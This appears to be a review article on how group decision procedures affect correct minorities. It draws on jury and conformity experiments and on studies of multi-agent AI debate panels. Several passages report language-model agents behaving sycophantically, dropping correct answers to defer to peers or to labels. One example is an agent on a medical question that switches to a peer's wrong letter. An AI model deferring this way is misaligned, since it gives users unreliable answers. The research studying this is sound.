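Writing a judgement down can help people resist a majority. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences Upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard had students in the 1950s pick which of three lines matched a fourth. The students sat behind partitions, and lights showed them what three other people had supposedly chosen. On 24 of the 36 judgements, the lights showed all three people choosing the same wrong answer.

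In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote nothing down followed the false majority 5.92 times on average. Those who first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad, and wiped it after each judgement, followed it 3.90 times. The average fell to 1.37 for students who wrote on paper that nobody would collect, and was almost the same, 1.38, for those who signed the paper and handed it in. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned paper still felt as if others could see it. Each condition had only 11 to 13 students. A more important limitation is that the apparent majority was wrong whenever it unanimously disagreed with a student, so sticking to a first answer could only help, whereas in a jury room it would also preserve mistakes.

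A similar effect appears in language models. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. The model then received advice from a fictitious second model and gave a final answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first choice and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. When the prompt showed its first choice, it switched only if the advice disagreed. It gave disagreeing advice more weight than a correct probability calculation would. The effect was much bigger in Ni and Zou's test of Qwen3.5-4B with its earlier answer hidden.

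The protection seems to come partly from labelling an answer as the agent's own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two replies, without changing the wording, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous opinion. All three of their small models moved towards the text labelled as their own. Moving a reply to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent may therefore defend an answer because it appears to be its own, whether or not the reasons for it are good. A bug that mixed up the agents' records could lead them to defend answers they never gave.

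### Showing preferences before reasons

The clearest human evidence against an early tally comes from experiments on choosing job candidates. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) used a "hidden profile" task, in which members have different information and must combine it to see which option is best. In three experiments, some participants saw bogus preferences from the other members before reading those members' information. They paid less attention to the information, and so were less likely to find the best candidate than participants who saw the information alone. This happened even when one of the other members appeared to favor the right candidate.

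In a fourth experiment, with 180 students in groups of three, groups that began by exchanging preferences again did worse (Jarrett, 2010, *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*). The risk is greatest for a correct minority, because its view often depends on a fact that the others haven't yet taken in. The finding may not carry over to AI panels whose agents all have the same documents, because those agents can notice different things but none has evidence that the others lack.

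The balance of peer answers can strongly affect an agent's accuracy. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) experimented with GPT-4o, using an answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, so the exact figures matter less than the steep rise between one and two correct peers.

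### How one round of debate erased dissent

Shu's experiment on code tracked dissent within the same panel from blind judgements through three rounds of debate. The panel judged 600 programs written by seven models outside it, and a program counted as correct if it passed its exercise's full set of tests. During the debate, the judges saw their peers' replies without names and in random order.

Close blind votes were a useful warning of error. The majority was right on 82.2% of all 600 programs, but on only 65.3% of the 98 programs that split the judges 4–3.

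Not every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, so Shu tracked the 291 programs with complete results throughout:

| Stage | Unanimous panels | 4–3 splits | Verdicts changed since the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind round | 39.5% | 10 | – |
| Debate round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| Debate round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Debate round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

Almost all the disagreement disappeared in the first round of debate, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The debate corrected two wrong decisions and reversed no correct ones. Of the 24 decisions that were wrong in the blind round, 16 had at least one dissenter, who must have been right because there were only two possible verdicts. After three rounds, 22 decisions were still wrong, and all 22 were unanimous. At most two of the 16 correct minorities had prevailed, and the final votes no longer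 showed the others' dissent.

Rechecking only the programs that drew disagreement would have found 16 of the 24 errors before the debate and none of the 22 afterwards. A smaller test, on 141 mathematics problems, had a similar result. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous wrong answers from one to seven.

### An outside check that came too late

Shu also tried adding evidence from outside the panel. A computer ran each program on a fixed fifth of its tests, and the pass or fail result replaced one judge's vote. Shu repeated this for each of the seven judges, making 2,037 substitutions per stage. Replacing one vote can change a seven-member majority only if the split is 4–3. Eight substitutions changed the decision in the blind round, all for the better, but none did after any round of debate.

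The eight corrections involved only two programs, so the benefit before the debate was small as well. The result also depends on giving the tests just one vote in seven. A program that fails any of these tests is wrong by the experiment's standard, so a sensible protocol would reject it however the judges voted. Deciding whether evidence should override a majority is much harder when the evidence is less conclusive.

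### The contested programs that dropped out

The 291 programs were not a representative sample of the original 600. Shu dropped a program from then on if any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed 277 programs in the first debate round. The judges had split 4–3 in the blind round on 31.1% of these programs, compared with 3.7% of the 323 that remained. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the rest.

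Comparing all 600 programs before the debate with only those that remained afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. Using the same programs throughout avoids this error but leaves mostly easy cases. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 cases that dropped out. With that judge removed, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round across 298 programs, so the sharp fall in disagreement doesn't depend on one unreliable judge. It remains unclear how debate would have affected the contested programs, where correct minorities are probably most common.

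### A second look without any peers

It would be natural to blame the lost dissent on peer pressure. Shu tested this by repeating the first debate round under different conditions, starting each time from the same blind verdicts. These are the results for the 280 programs that had complete data in every condition:

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---:|
| Blind round, for comparison | 43.2% |
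| A request to take a second careful look, with no peer verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Simply asking the judges to look again produced about four-fifths of the increase. Seeing real verdicts added six points, and seeing reasons added another four. Those four points may not be due to persuasion, because the prompts with reasons were also longer and laid out differently.

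In the main debate, 96.3% of the judges' changes went towards the majority of the verdicts they had seen, but this figure alone is weak evidence of conformity. Judges changed about as many verdicts when they saw no peers, and the panels still moved most of the way to unanimity, so many of those changes must also have gone towards the majority. The random verdicts are more direct evidence that labels can steer judges, since 89.5% of changes went towards a majority that had nothing to do with the program. However, 82% of the random verdicts were "correct", to match the judges' own habits, and most of the programs really were correct, so some of these changes may have happened without the labels' influence.

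Hao and colleagues also found that agents often change their answers without any pressure from peers. They gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 exam questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, an agent changed its answer 37.0% of the time when asked to reflect alone, 46.9% after seeing its peers' answers, and 50.6% after seeing their reasons as well (full debate). Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was 76.2% accurate after the blind round and 77.35% accurate after either private reflection or full debate, but debate used 57% more text. Full debate produced the right majority answer on 107 questions that reflection got wrong, and the reverse happened on another 107.

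The wording of the request also affects how often models change their answers. In a separate test by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. The rate also varies widely between models. When asked to reflect on questions from the main exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

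Second looks do not always lead to agreement, however. Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds on questions that had first split three copies of a small model. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reflected alone. In Shu's experiment, a single second look brought a net 71% of the split panels into agreement. The two studies used different models, and Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, which makes accidental agreement easier than on the many questions in Batra and colleagues' study that had more options.

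Batra and colleagues also found that, after three rounds, debate had produced more unanimous wrong answers than private reflection in all three models, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. So peers can do harm beyond that of private reflection, but a designer can measure this extra harm only by running private reflection separately. Ni and Zou found an extreme case in a free debate, where 414 of the 648 agents that were right in the first round later switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only two adopted a peer's answer. They could not explain why.

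### Putting the steps in order

The easiest of these choices is to keep every blind judgement permanently, with its reasons, in a log that later rounds cannot overwrite. Storage costs almost nothing, and without the log nobody can tell that a unanimous panel once had a dissenter. The main argument against relying on the log is that first answers are often worse than second ones. On the questions that divided the GPT-4o agents, reflection alone raised individual accuracy from 36.9% to 42.2%. The protocol should therefore keep first answers as evidence but not let them determine the final decision.

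Designers also need to decide separately whether to show agents their own entries. Seeing its entry would probably help a model that gives in as readily as Qwen3.5-4B did when its first answer was missing, but it could also make an agent keep a wrong answer. A designer can run the same questions with and without visible entries and compare how many right answers the agents abandon and how many wrong ones they fix. Agents that repeat their old answers without reading the new arguments would abandon few right answers but also fix few wrong ones.

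The evidence also favors discussing the question before showing any tally. Agents could begin by posting observations without verdicts, such as "this function fails when the list is empty". Others could check that claim before they learn how many agents think the program is correct. This takes an extra round and may add little if every agent has already noticed the same things. It also doesn't hide opinions completely, since an agent that reports a bug largely reveals its vote. Nor does hiding the tally stop a persuasive but wrong argument from swaying agents. When Batra and colleagues removed the final answer from peers' replies and left the reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B still moved more than twice as far towards the peers' view as it did when it saw only their answers.

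Outside checks, such as tests, calculations or searches for a source, should come straight after the blind round. Shu recommends running them before any second look, because even a private one removes disagreement. If the panel can't check every verdict, the blind votes are a partial guide to which ones to check. In Shu's full set, the 4–3 splits made up 16% of the programs and contained about a third of the majority's errors. A panel that checked only those would miss the other two-thirds, including every case where all seven judges made the same mistake. Checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would at least show how common these shared mistakes are.

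A check can also mislead the panel if agents treat it as more complete than it is. A program that passes a fifth of the tests may still have a bug that one careful judge has found, and that judge could give in if told only that the program "passed". Telling agents exactly which inputs the check covered is safer. The log should also include every unreadable reply and mark the case as unresolved, because the programs that Shu lost to unreadable replies were the ones that most needed another check.

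## Setting the order of speaking and voting

After the blind round and any outside checks, the program that runs an AI panel can start the discussion by calling the agents one at a time, so that each reads all the earlier replies, or by collecting a full round of replies and releasing them together. Juries can similarly vote in turn around the table or all at once.

### How the order of votes creates a local majority

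If six jurors are split 3–3 and vote aloud in turn, the three who favor conviction may happen to vote first. The fourth juror, who favors acquittal, then hears three guilty votes and can't know that the last two jurors also favor acquittal. The guilty faction is now a local majority, meaning that it looks like the majority only because of the voting order. If the fourth juror gives in, the fifth faces a count of 4–0, and an evenly divided jury may finish its first poll with a lopsided vote for guilt.

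James Davis and colleagues tested this situation with mock juries in 1988. Some juries voted in a set order and others voted simultaneously, either early or after some discussion. Devine and colleagues report that in the early poll, jurors who favored acquittal but voted fourth, after three guilty votes, changed sides about five times as often as jurors who voted simultaneously. There was no such increase in the later poll. Jurors who favored conviction and had just heard three votes for acquittal changed sides unusually often in both polls, especially the later one. The leniency asymmetry may explain the difference, since discussion gives jurors time to raise doubts.

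The juries also acquitted more often when the acquittal faction voted first (75% of the time) than when everyone voted at once (69%) or when the guilty faction voted first (61%). A single switched vote should matter most in juries like these, which started with no majority.

In 1989, Davis and colleagues studied juries split 4–2. When the two minority members voted first, the third voter, who belonged to the majority, was much more likely to change sides than in a simultaneous vote. Voting order can therefore help a minority as well as hurt it. These switches may change few verdicts, however, because most jurors in a poll don't vote at the point where one faction's votes end and the other's begin, and the jury can keep deliberating afterward.

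In a 1981 study by Norbert Kerr, the first change of side during deliberation predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did, and juries rarely reversed direction once they had started to move. Early switches may therefore influence the verdict, but the first juror to switch may instead be responding to the stronger case, which would win anyway. Devine and colleagues conclude that polling order can change individual votes but that its influence on verdicts is unclear.

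Order also affects numerical answers. In a 1993 experiment by Davis and colleagues, jurors on mock civil juries recommended different damages depending on whether the figures given before theirs had been rising or falling, especially when the poll came after five minutes of discussion. An AI panel whose agents estimate a cost or a probability one at a time could show the same effect.

The order of questions can also affect verdicts. In a 1984 study by Davis and colleagues, mock juries considered three charges, with aggravated battery always second. They convicted on it more often when they took the charges from most to least serious than in the reverse order. A conviction on one charge also made a conviction on the next more likely. If an AI panel votes separately on each part of a question, the program can keep earlier results from influencing later votes by hiding all results until the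 last vote is in.

Devine and colleagues suggest that a foreperson may gain influence by starting a poll with jurors known to share the foreperson's view. An AI agent that chooses who speaks next would have the same power, so leaving that choice to ordinary code is safer.

### When it makes sense to follow earlier votes

The fourth juror may have a good reason to switch, because three people reaching the same verdict on the same evidence is some indication that they are right. Economists call a run of votes an information cascade when each person reasonably follows the earlier votes and so adds no information. Someone who conforms would follow the earlier votes even if those votes were no guide to the right answer.

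Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, tested this with groups of twelve students. A die roll selected one of two cups. The red cup held three red marbles and one blue, and the blue cup held the reverse. Each student privately saw one marble, which then went back into the cup, and the group voted on which cup it was. Red stood for guilt, though the students weren't told so. Each student earned $4 if the group was correct, $2 if it wrongly chose blue and nothing if it wrongly chose red, so a student who expects to decide the outcome should vote red only if the chance that the cup is red is at least two-thirds.

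A cascade can start after only two votes:

1. The first student sees a red marble. The chance that the cup is red is now 3/4, so the student votes red.
2. The second student also sees a red marble. Together with the first vote, this raises the chance to 9/10, and the student votes red.
3. The third student sees a blue marble. Two red marbles and one blue still leave a 3/4 chance that the cup is red, so the sensible vote is red.
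4. Every later student is in the same position as the third. Their votes will be red whatever they see, so the votes carry no new information.

Twelve votes for red could then be based on only two marbles. If the cup is blue, the first two students will both draw a red marble one time in 16.

This reasoning depends on the first two votes being independent. If the second student had seen only the same marble as the first, the two votes would provide only as much evidence as one marble. The third student's blue marble would cancel that evidence, leaving a 50% chance, and the sensible vote would be blue. For the same reason, an agent has less reason to follow three copies of one AI model, whose errors are correlated, than three independent judges.

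The students followed earlier votes less than they should have according to the theory. When they should have voted red despite a blue marble, they did so 83% of the time if a red verdict required unanimity and 64% if it required ten of the twelve votes. When they should have voted blue despite a red marble, they did so in only 6 of 41 cases. By voting according to their own marbles, they gave later voters information that a cascade would have hidden.

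Voting in turn had mixed effects on accuracy:

| Votes needed for a red verdict | Correct when students voted in turn | Correct when they voted simultaneously |
|---|---:|---:|
| All twelve | 61% | 65% |
| Ten of twelve | 75% | 50% |

The large gain in the second row comes mostly from the demanding decision rule. Students who voted simultaneously reached ten red votes in only 2 of 60 rounds, so they missed nearly every red cup. Hearing earlier red votes helped groups reach the threshold, but it also led them to 7 wrong red verdicts in 100 rounds, compared with none in the simultaneous votes. The students couldn't discuss what they had seen, so they could learn about one another's marbles only from the votes.

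In another laboratory experiment, reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, people took turns choosing between two answers. Majorities were wrong more often when people could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. The paper contrasts this with recent experiments in which groups became more accurate when people voted independently first and then revised their votes. This supports holding a blind round before participants discuss in turn.

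Sharing the evidence itself would prevent a cascade. If everyone could see all twelve marbles, most of the marbles would match the right cup about 95% of the time. This is another reason for agents to post observations, such as a failed test, before they give verdicts.

### Letting junior members go first

Some courts have long had junior members give their opinions or vote first. The usual rationale is that juniors who have heard a superior's opinion may be reluctant to contradict it. In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, judges in capital cases give their opinions starting "from the side", where the less senior judges sat, but in cases about ritual purity they start with the most senior. The American Articles of War of 1806 required officers on a court-martial to vote beginning with the youngest in commission.

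In *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024) note that such rules help a group hear every view but may also lead it to neglect some expert views. A group can have several hierarchies, based on age, rank or reputation, and it may be hard to justify using one of them to set the order.

Having junior judges speak first also does not protect the senior judge from pressure to conform. A senior judge who speaks last may face juniors who all agree, perhaps because each followed the one before. An experiment with AI agents tested a similar situation.

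### Putting the stronger model first or last

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) built three-agent panels from two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the stronger agent either first or last. Each agent read everything said so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the panel's answer.

The stronger model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weaker one was GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small or Ministral 14B. All ten pairings were well behind the best models of late 2026. Each panel answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, mostly on university-level subjects and algebra. The researchers measured influence by counting how often the panel ended with the stronger model's answer. They included only questions on which the two models had disagreed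 when answering alone and the panel had ended with one of their two answers.

The stronger agent prevailed in 79.8% of these disagreements when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The panels' overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. On their own, the stronger models averaged 62.3% accuracy and the weaker ones 41.3%.

A lone agent usually won against two others, whereas in a typical jury the initial majority nearly always prevails. The weaker model had two of the three seats, so a vote without discussion would almost always have produced its answer. Discussion let many lone agents with the correct answer win, and they won more often when they spoke first.

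Accuracy rose much less than influence did. The influence measure covered only about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift means that the stronger model's answer replaced the weaker one's on roughly nine questions in every hundred. The net gain was just over two correct answers per hundred questions. In some of the other replacements the weaker model must have been right, and in many both models were probably wrong.

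Xu and colleagues call the pattern first-speaker bias, but their design changes both when the stronger agent speaks and what it has read by then. When it speaks last, it has just read replies from two copies of the same model, the second of which had read the first's reply. The two replies form a local majority but may amount to little more than one opinion. The experiment had no condition that placed the stronger agent between the two copies, which would have helped separate the effects.

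When the stronger agent spoke last, each extra point of advantage in solo accuracy was associated with 0.9 points more influence and a smaller penalty for going last. The accuracy gain from letting the stronger agent speak first didn't change significantly with the size of its advantage.

### Making the last speaker harder to persuade

Xu and colleagues then left the stronger agent in last place and changed its instructions. One prompt described it as low in agreeableness, a standard personality trait. It told the agent to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it. A high-agreeableness prompt told agents to accommodate others and move towards compromise. These are the results, with the two unprompted orders for comparison:

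| Arrangement | Stronger model's answer prevails | Panel accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stronger agent first, no personality prompts | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Stronger agent last, no personality prompts | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last, stronger agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last, stronger agent less agreeable and weaker agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Last, weaker agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
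| Last, stronger agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

Making the stronger agent less agreeable recovered almost half of its lost influence and most of the lost accuracy. Also making the weaker agents more agreeable gave the stronger agent still more influence, but the panel became less accurate. The weaker agents were sometimes right, and a panel in which they always defer makes less use of what they know. The worst arrangement was one in which an agreeable stronger agent went last, which did slightly worse than the stronger agent working alone.

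The low-agreeableness prompt has the same weakness as any rule that favors one agent. It helped when the more accurate model received it but did harm when the less accurate one did. The experiment didn't test the prompt on a stronger agent that spoke first, so it is unclear whether the benefits of the prompt and the speaking order add up.

### Why later answers won in another experiment

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict these results, because it found that answers in later positions had more influence. In the main tests, ten agents running on the same model answered independently, and each then received the others' answers in a single prompt. The researchers changed only the order of the answers in that prompt.

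Researchers used an answer key to place the correct answers last. With this order, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logical deduction problems rose to 64.0%, from 41.2% after an ordinary debate. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.4%, and qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%. In a separate test with up to 80 answers, results moved towards whichever view came later in the list, whether or not it was correct.

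The two experiments point to different effects of order. In a panel that speaks in turn, the first answer can shape every later one, and other agents may have repeated its argument twice before the last agent speaks. Zhang and colleagues' agents all wrote their first answers before any of them read a list of answers, so moving an answer within the list could change only how much attention the reader gave to each one. Those models seem to have favored text near the end. Both effects could occur in the same debate.

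The list effect may also depend on the model and the list's length, since Batra and colleagues found almost no effect when agents read responses from only two peers.

A real panel has no answer key, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. This usually scored higher than ordinary debate, by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction and 2.0 for GPT-4o-mini. But on the same problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 50.0% with the reordered debate and 54.0% by voting on independent answers. The method is also a poor choice for protecting a correct minority, because it gives the most influential position to the answer that already has the most support.

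### Choosing an order for an AI panel

Simultaneous rounds are the best default. No agent sees a partial tally, so no local majority can form within a round, and the agents can reply in parallel. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert point out that people who vote by raising their hands often glance at influential colleagues first, but a program can hold every reply until the last one arrives. It should then shuffle the replies separately for each agent, so that no answer always comes last. The main drawback is that an agent can't respond to a new point until the next round.

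Agents sometimes have to work in turn, for example when each one tests a change that the previous one made. A random order is fair on average and needs no information about the agents. With a 3–3 split, it puts all of one faction first in only 2 of the 20 possible arrangements. Randomizing does not reduce the problem in those two arrangements, so close cases are worth rerunning in reverse order to see whether the answer changes. The program also has to shuffle individual agents, because if it only picks a random starting point in a list sorted by model, copies of the same model will still speak one after another.

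Rotating the order from question to question guarantees that every agent speaks first equally often, which random draws achieve only in the long run. Rotation doesn't remove the first speaker's advantage on any one question. Rotating between rounds of the same discussion probably helps less, because only the first speaker in the first round answers without having read the other agents' answers.

Letting the least influential agent speak first makes sense if the others defer to rank. Xu and colleagues' weaker-first order resembles the old court rule, but it lowered accuracy. Their prompts didn't tell the agents which model was stronger, so the agents had no rank to defer to. The rule might work better where agents see titles or track records, although hiding that information may be simpler.

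Boyer-Kassem and Imbert propose a different way to protect sincere votes. The group asks for a vote for one option, then for the other, and keeps alternating until one side has no more volunteers. In their computer model, people vote for whichever option is closer to a mix of their own view and the average of the votes so far. Suppose the options are 0.25 and 0.75. After two votes for 0.25 and one for 0.75, the average is about 0.42. Someone whose view is 0.58 would normally choose 0.75, but if they give equal weight to the group average, the mix is just under 0.50 and they vote for 0.25. Alternating keeps the average near the middle and almost eliminates these switches in the model.

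An AI panel that has stored its blind votes can alternate speakers from the two sides without asking for volunteers. If seven agents are split 5–2, both members of the minority can then speak before their side falls more than one vote behind in the votes revealed so far. The evidence for alternating comes from a model of human voters, so a designer would need to test it on agents. Alternating also gives a weak minority as much early attention as a strong one.

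Putting the strongest agent first is the only one of these orders that depends on knowing who is likely to be right. Consider disagreements in which exactly one side is right, and let *q* be the share in which that side is the agent the designer favors. If speaking first raises that agent's chance of prevailing by 21 percentage points, whether it is right or wrong, the change in the panel's accuracy on these questions is

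$$\Delta = 0.21\,q - 0.21\,(1-q) = 0.21\,(2q-1)$$

If the favored agent is right in 80% of these disagreements, moving it to the front gains about 13 correct answers per 100. At 50% the move gains nothing, and at 30% it loses about 8. A panel of identical copies has no strongest agent to put first. In a mixed panel, the best opener for chemistry questions may be a poor one for legal questions, so a designer should estimate *q* from test questions of the same kind rather than rely on a model's general reputation.

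## Hiding names, votes and tallies

The program that sets the order of replies also controls what agents learn about who wrote them. Designers tend to call any restriction of this kind anonymity, but a protocol can hide four different things, each with its own effect on a correct minority:

| What the protocol hides | How this could help a correct minority | How this could harm it |
|---|---|---|
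| Who wrote an argument | Others can't dismiss a good argument because a low-ranking member made it | Others can't give extra attention to a lone expert |
| Who cast a vote | Members can vote against the group without facing pressure | Dissenters can give up unnoticed and can't find their allies |
| How many hold each view | A lone dissenter doesn't learn that nobody agrees | Two dissenters may each believe they are alone |
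| Which earlier answer was the agent's own | The agent can't defer to an answer just because a peer gave it | The agent has no position of its own to defend |

Courts have hidden different combinations of names, votes and tallies. In *Publicity and Secrecy in Jury Proceedings*, Elster describes a French law of 1836 under which each juror wrote yes or no out of the others' sight and handed the folded slip to the foreman. The foreman announced the result without the numbers, so the other jurors learned neither the individual votes nor the tally. Danish courts, where judges and jurors set the sentence together, publish the number of votes for each penalty but not who cast them.

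Open voting can also hide dissent. Elster cites the worry that jurors who suspect their view is unpopular will look around before raising a hand. If several jurors who share a view do this at once, it may get no votes. With a secret ballot, they would at least learn that they have allies, though not who those allies are.

Finding allies can change a jury's decision. Devine and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori with six-person mock juries split 4–2 in a death-penalty case. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group. These juries never chose the death penalty and usually hung, whereas juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose the death penalty.

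### Secret ballots and hung juries

Kerr and MacCoun (1985), in *The effects of jury size and polling method*, predicted that juries would hang less often when they voted secretly. If secrecy shields dissenters from pressure, the opposite should happen, because fewer holdouts would give in. Earlier studies had failed to confirm the prediction, and Kerr and MacCoun thought this was probably because those studies had too few participants or used cases that weren't close enough. They had 612 students, in same-sex groups of 3, 6 or 12, deliberate on nine armed robbery cases, with some groups voting by secret written ballot and others by a show of hands.

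Kerr and MacCoun found that in close cases, juries of six and twelve hung less often when they voted secretly. Devine and colleagues report that the same study found fewer hung juries with secret ballots among groups of twelve, but more among groups of six. Kerr and MacCoun make no exception for six-person juries in their abstract, and they detected no difference between the two sizes in how groups reached decisions. Their account should take precedence because they ran the study, but the twelve-person result is safer to rely on because both accounts agree on it.

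Elster quotes Kerr and MacCoun's explanation that a public vote may "force early commitment" to a position. A juror who has raised a hand for acquittal can't easily switch later without looking inconsistent or indecisive. A public vote can therefore keep a dissenter from giving in when they would have quietly done so after a secret one.

But public commitment also makes it harder for the majority to change its mind. If ten jurors have openly voted to convict, a correct minority of two has to persuade them to reverse their votes in front of everyone. A lower rate of hung juries doesn't show which side changed position, or whether the extra verdicts were right.

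Elster points out that this explanation depends on repeated voting. Forepersons in the experiment could call repeated ballots until the jury agreed, so jurors had an earlier public vote to stick to. With a single ballot, they would have no earlier vote. An AI panel that votes only once, after discussion ends, could therefore keep that vote secret without losing any commitment.

Commitment to an answer may not require making it public, since Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted a false majority equally well whether or not they signed their answers. Privately recording an agent's answer might therefore give the agent a position to defend without revealing that position to its peers.

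Secrecy also affects when people change their minds. Devine and colleagues report that in a 1976 study by James Davis and colleagues, opinions shifted quickly at first and then more slowly on privately polled juries, while the reverse happened on publicly polled ones. Jurors polled publicly may have felt committed to their early votes, then changed their minds faster as they saw others switch. Comparing open and secret voting after one round may therefore give a designer a different result from comparing them after four.

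### Secret ballots in real felony trials

Evidence from real juries seems to point the other way. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) used questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Jurors reported what verdict they would have reached as a "one-person jury", and were counted as dissenters if this private verdict differed from the jury's overall result. 38% of the juries had at least one dissenter. Of the 351 dissenters, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out and hung the jury.

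Dissenters were more likely than other jurors to say their jury had used a secret ballot. The share was 37% among jurors who agreed with the majority, 47% among dissenters who went along with it, and 53% among holdouts. Waters and Hans then adjusted for other factors, including how certain jurors were on the first vote. Holdouts were still significantly more likely than dissenters who went along to come from juries with secret ballots, but only among dissenters who favored acquittal.

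These figures fit the idea that secrecy protects dissent, but they could also arise because juries that are already arguing choose secret ballots to calm things down. Waters and Hans note that secret ballots and early votes tend to occur together and are more likely in contentious cases. The 47% figure also supports this explanation, because it comes from dissenters who gave in. Kerr and MacCoun's result is better evidence of cause because they compared voting methods in an experiment, although their students had much less at stake than the felony jurors.

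### How labels for "self" and "peer" affect agents

Experiments with AI agents have mostly tested the last row of the table, whether an agent can tell its own earlier answer from a peer's. One multiple-choice medical question described a baby with persistent diarrhea after an intestinal infection. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose. Its peer's reasoning also pointed to lactose, but the peer chose the letter for fructose intolerance. The first agent repeated its argument for the right answer, then switched to the peer's letter. In a second run, the agent kept the right answer when the prompt didn't show which reply was its own.

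*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) distinguishes two errors that an agent can make. One is sycophancy, which is deferring to a peer despite having better grounds for its own answer. The other is self-bias, which is sticking to an answer because the answer is its own.

Their model adapts the one in *Debate or Vote*, in which every reply adds the same weight to the answer it supports, by letting an agent's own reply and a peer's reply add different amounts. Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight of 6 and its peer's answer a weight of 4. If each reply adds 1, the weights become 7 and 5, and the agent has a 42% chance of giving the peer's answer next. If the peer's reply adds 4 because it is labelled as a peer's, the weights become 7 and 8, and the chance rises to 53%, so the agent now leans towards the answer it initially had less reason to believe.

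In general, the chance that the agent gives the peer's answer, minus the chance that it repeats its own, is

$$\Delta = \frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

The *a* terms are the weights before the agent reads the replies, the *w* terms are the amounts the replies add, and *A* is the total weight afterwards. The first bracket reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects the labels alone. Choi and colleagues estimate the effect of the labels by measuring this gap with and without the labels and taking the difference.

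The standard prompt introduced the agent's earlier reply as "your most recent opinion" and then listed the other agents' opinions. The anonymized prompt listed both replies in random order as the opinions of two numbered agents. Five copies of one model answered each question, and each copy saw one peer's reply. These are the results for professional medicine, counting only cases in which the agent and its peer had disagreed:

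| Model | Gave peer's answer, labels shown | Kept own answer, labels shown | Gave peer's answer, labels hidden | Kept own answer, labels hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

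With the labels hidden, most models chose each of the two answers about equally often, as the theoretical model predicts for identical copies, since neither copy's reply is better on average. Choi and colleagues also tested graduate-level science, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. Labels pushed agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. Both exceptions involved Mistral, which on mathematics kept its own answer 53.5% of the time with labels and 45.9% without them. The effect of the labels grew in a second round of debate. All five models tested are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

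### Fewer wrong switches, but little change in accuracy

Hiding the labels made agents less likely to give up right answers, but also less likely to correct wrong ones. The first effect was usually larger. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate of abandoning a right answer for a wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of correcting a wrong answer after seeing a right one fell by 14.9%.

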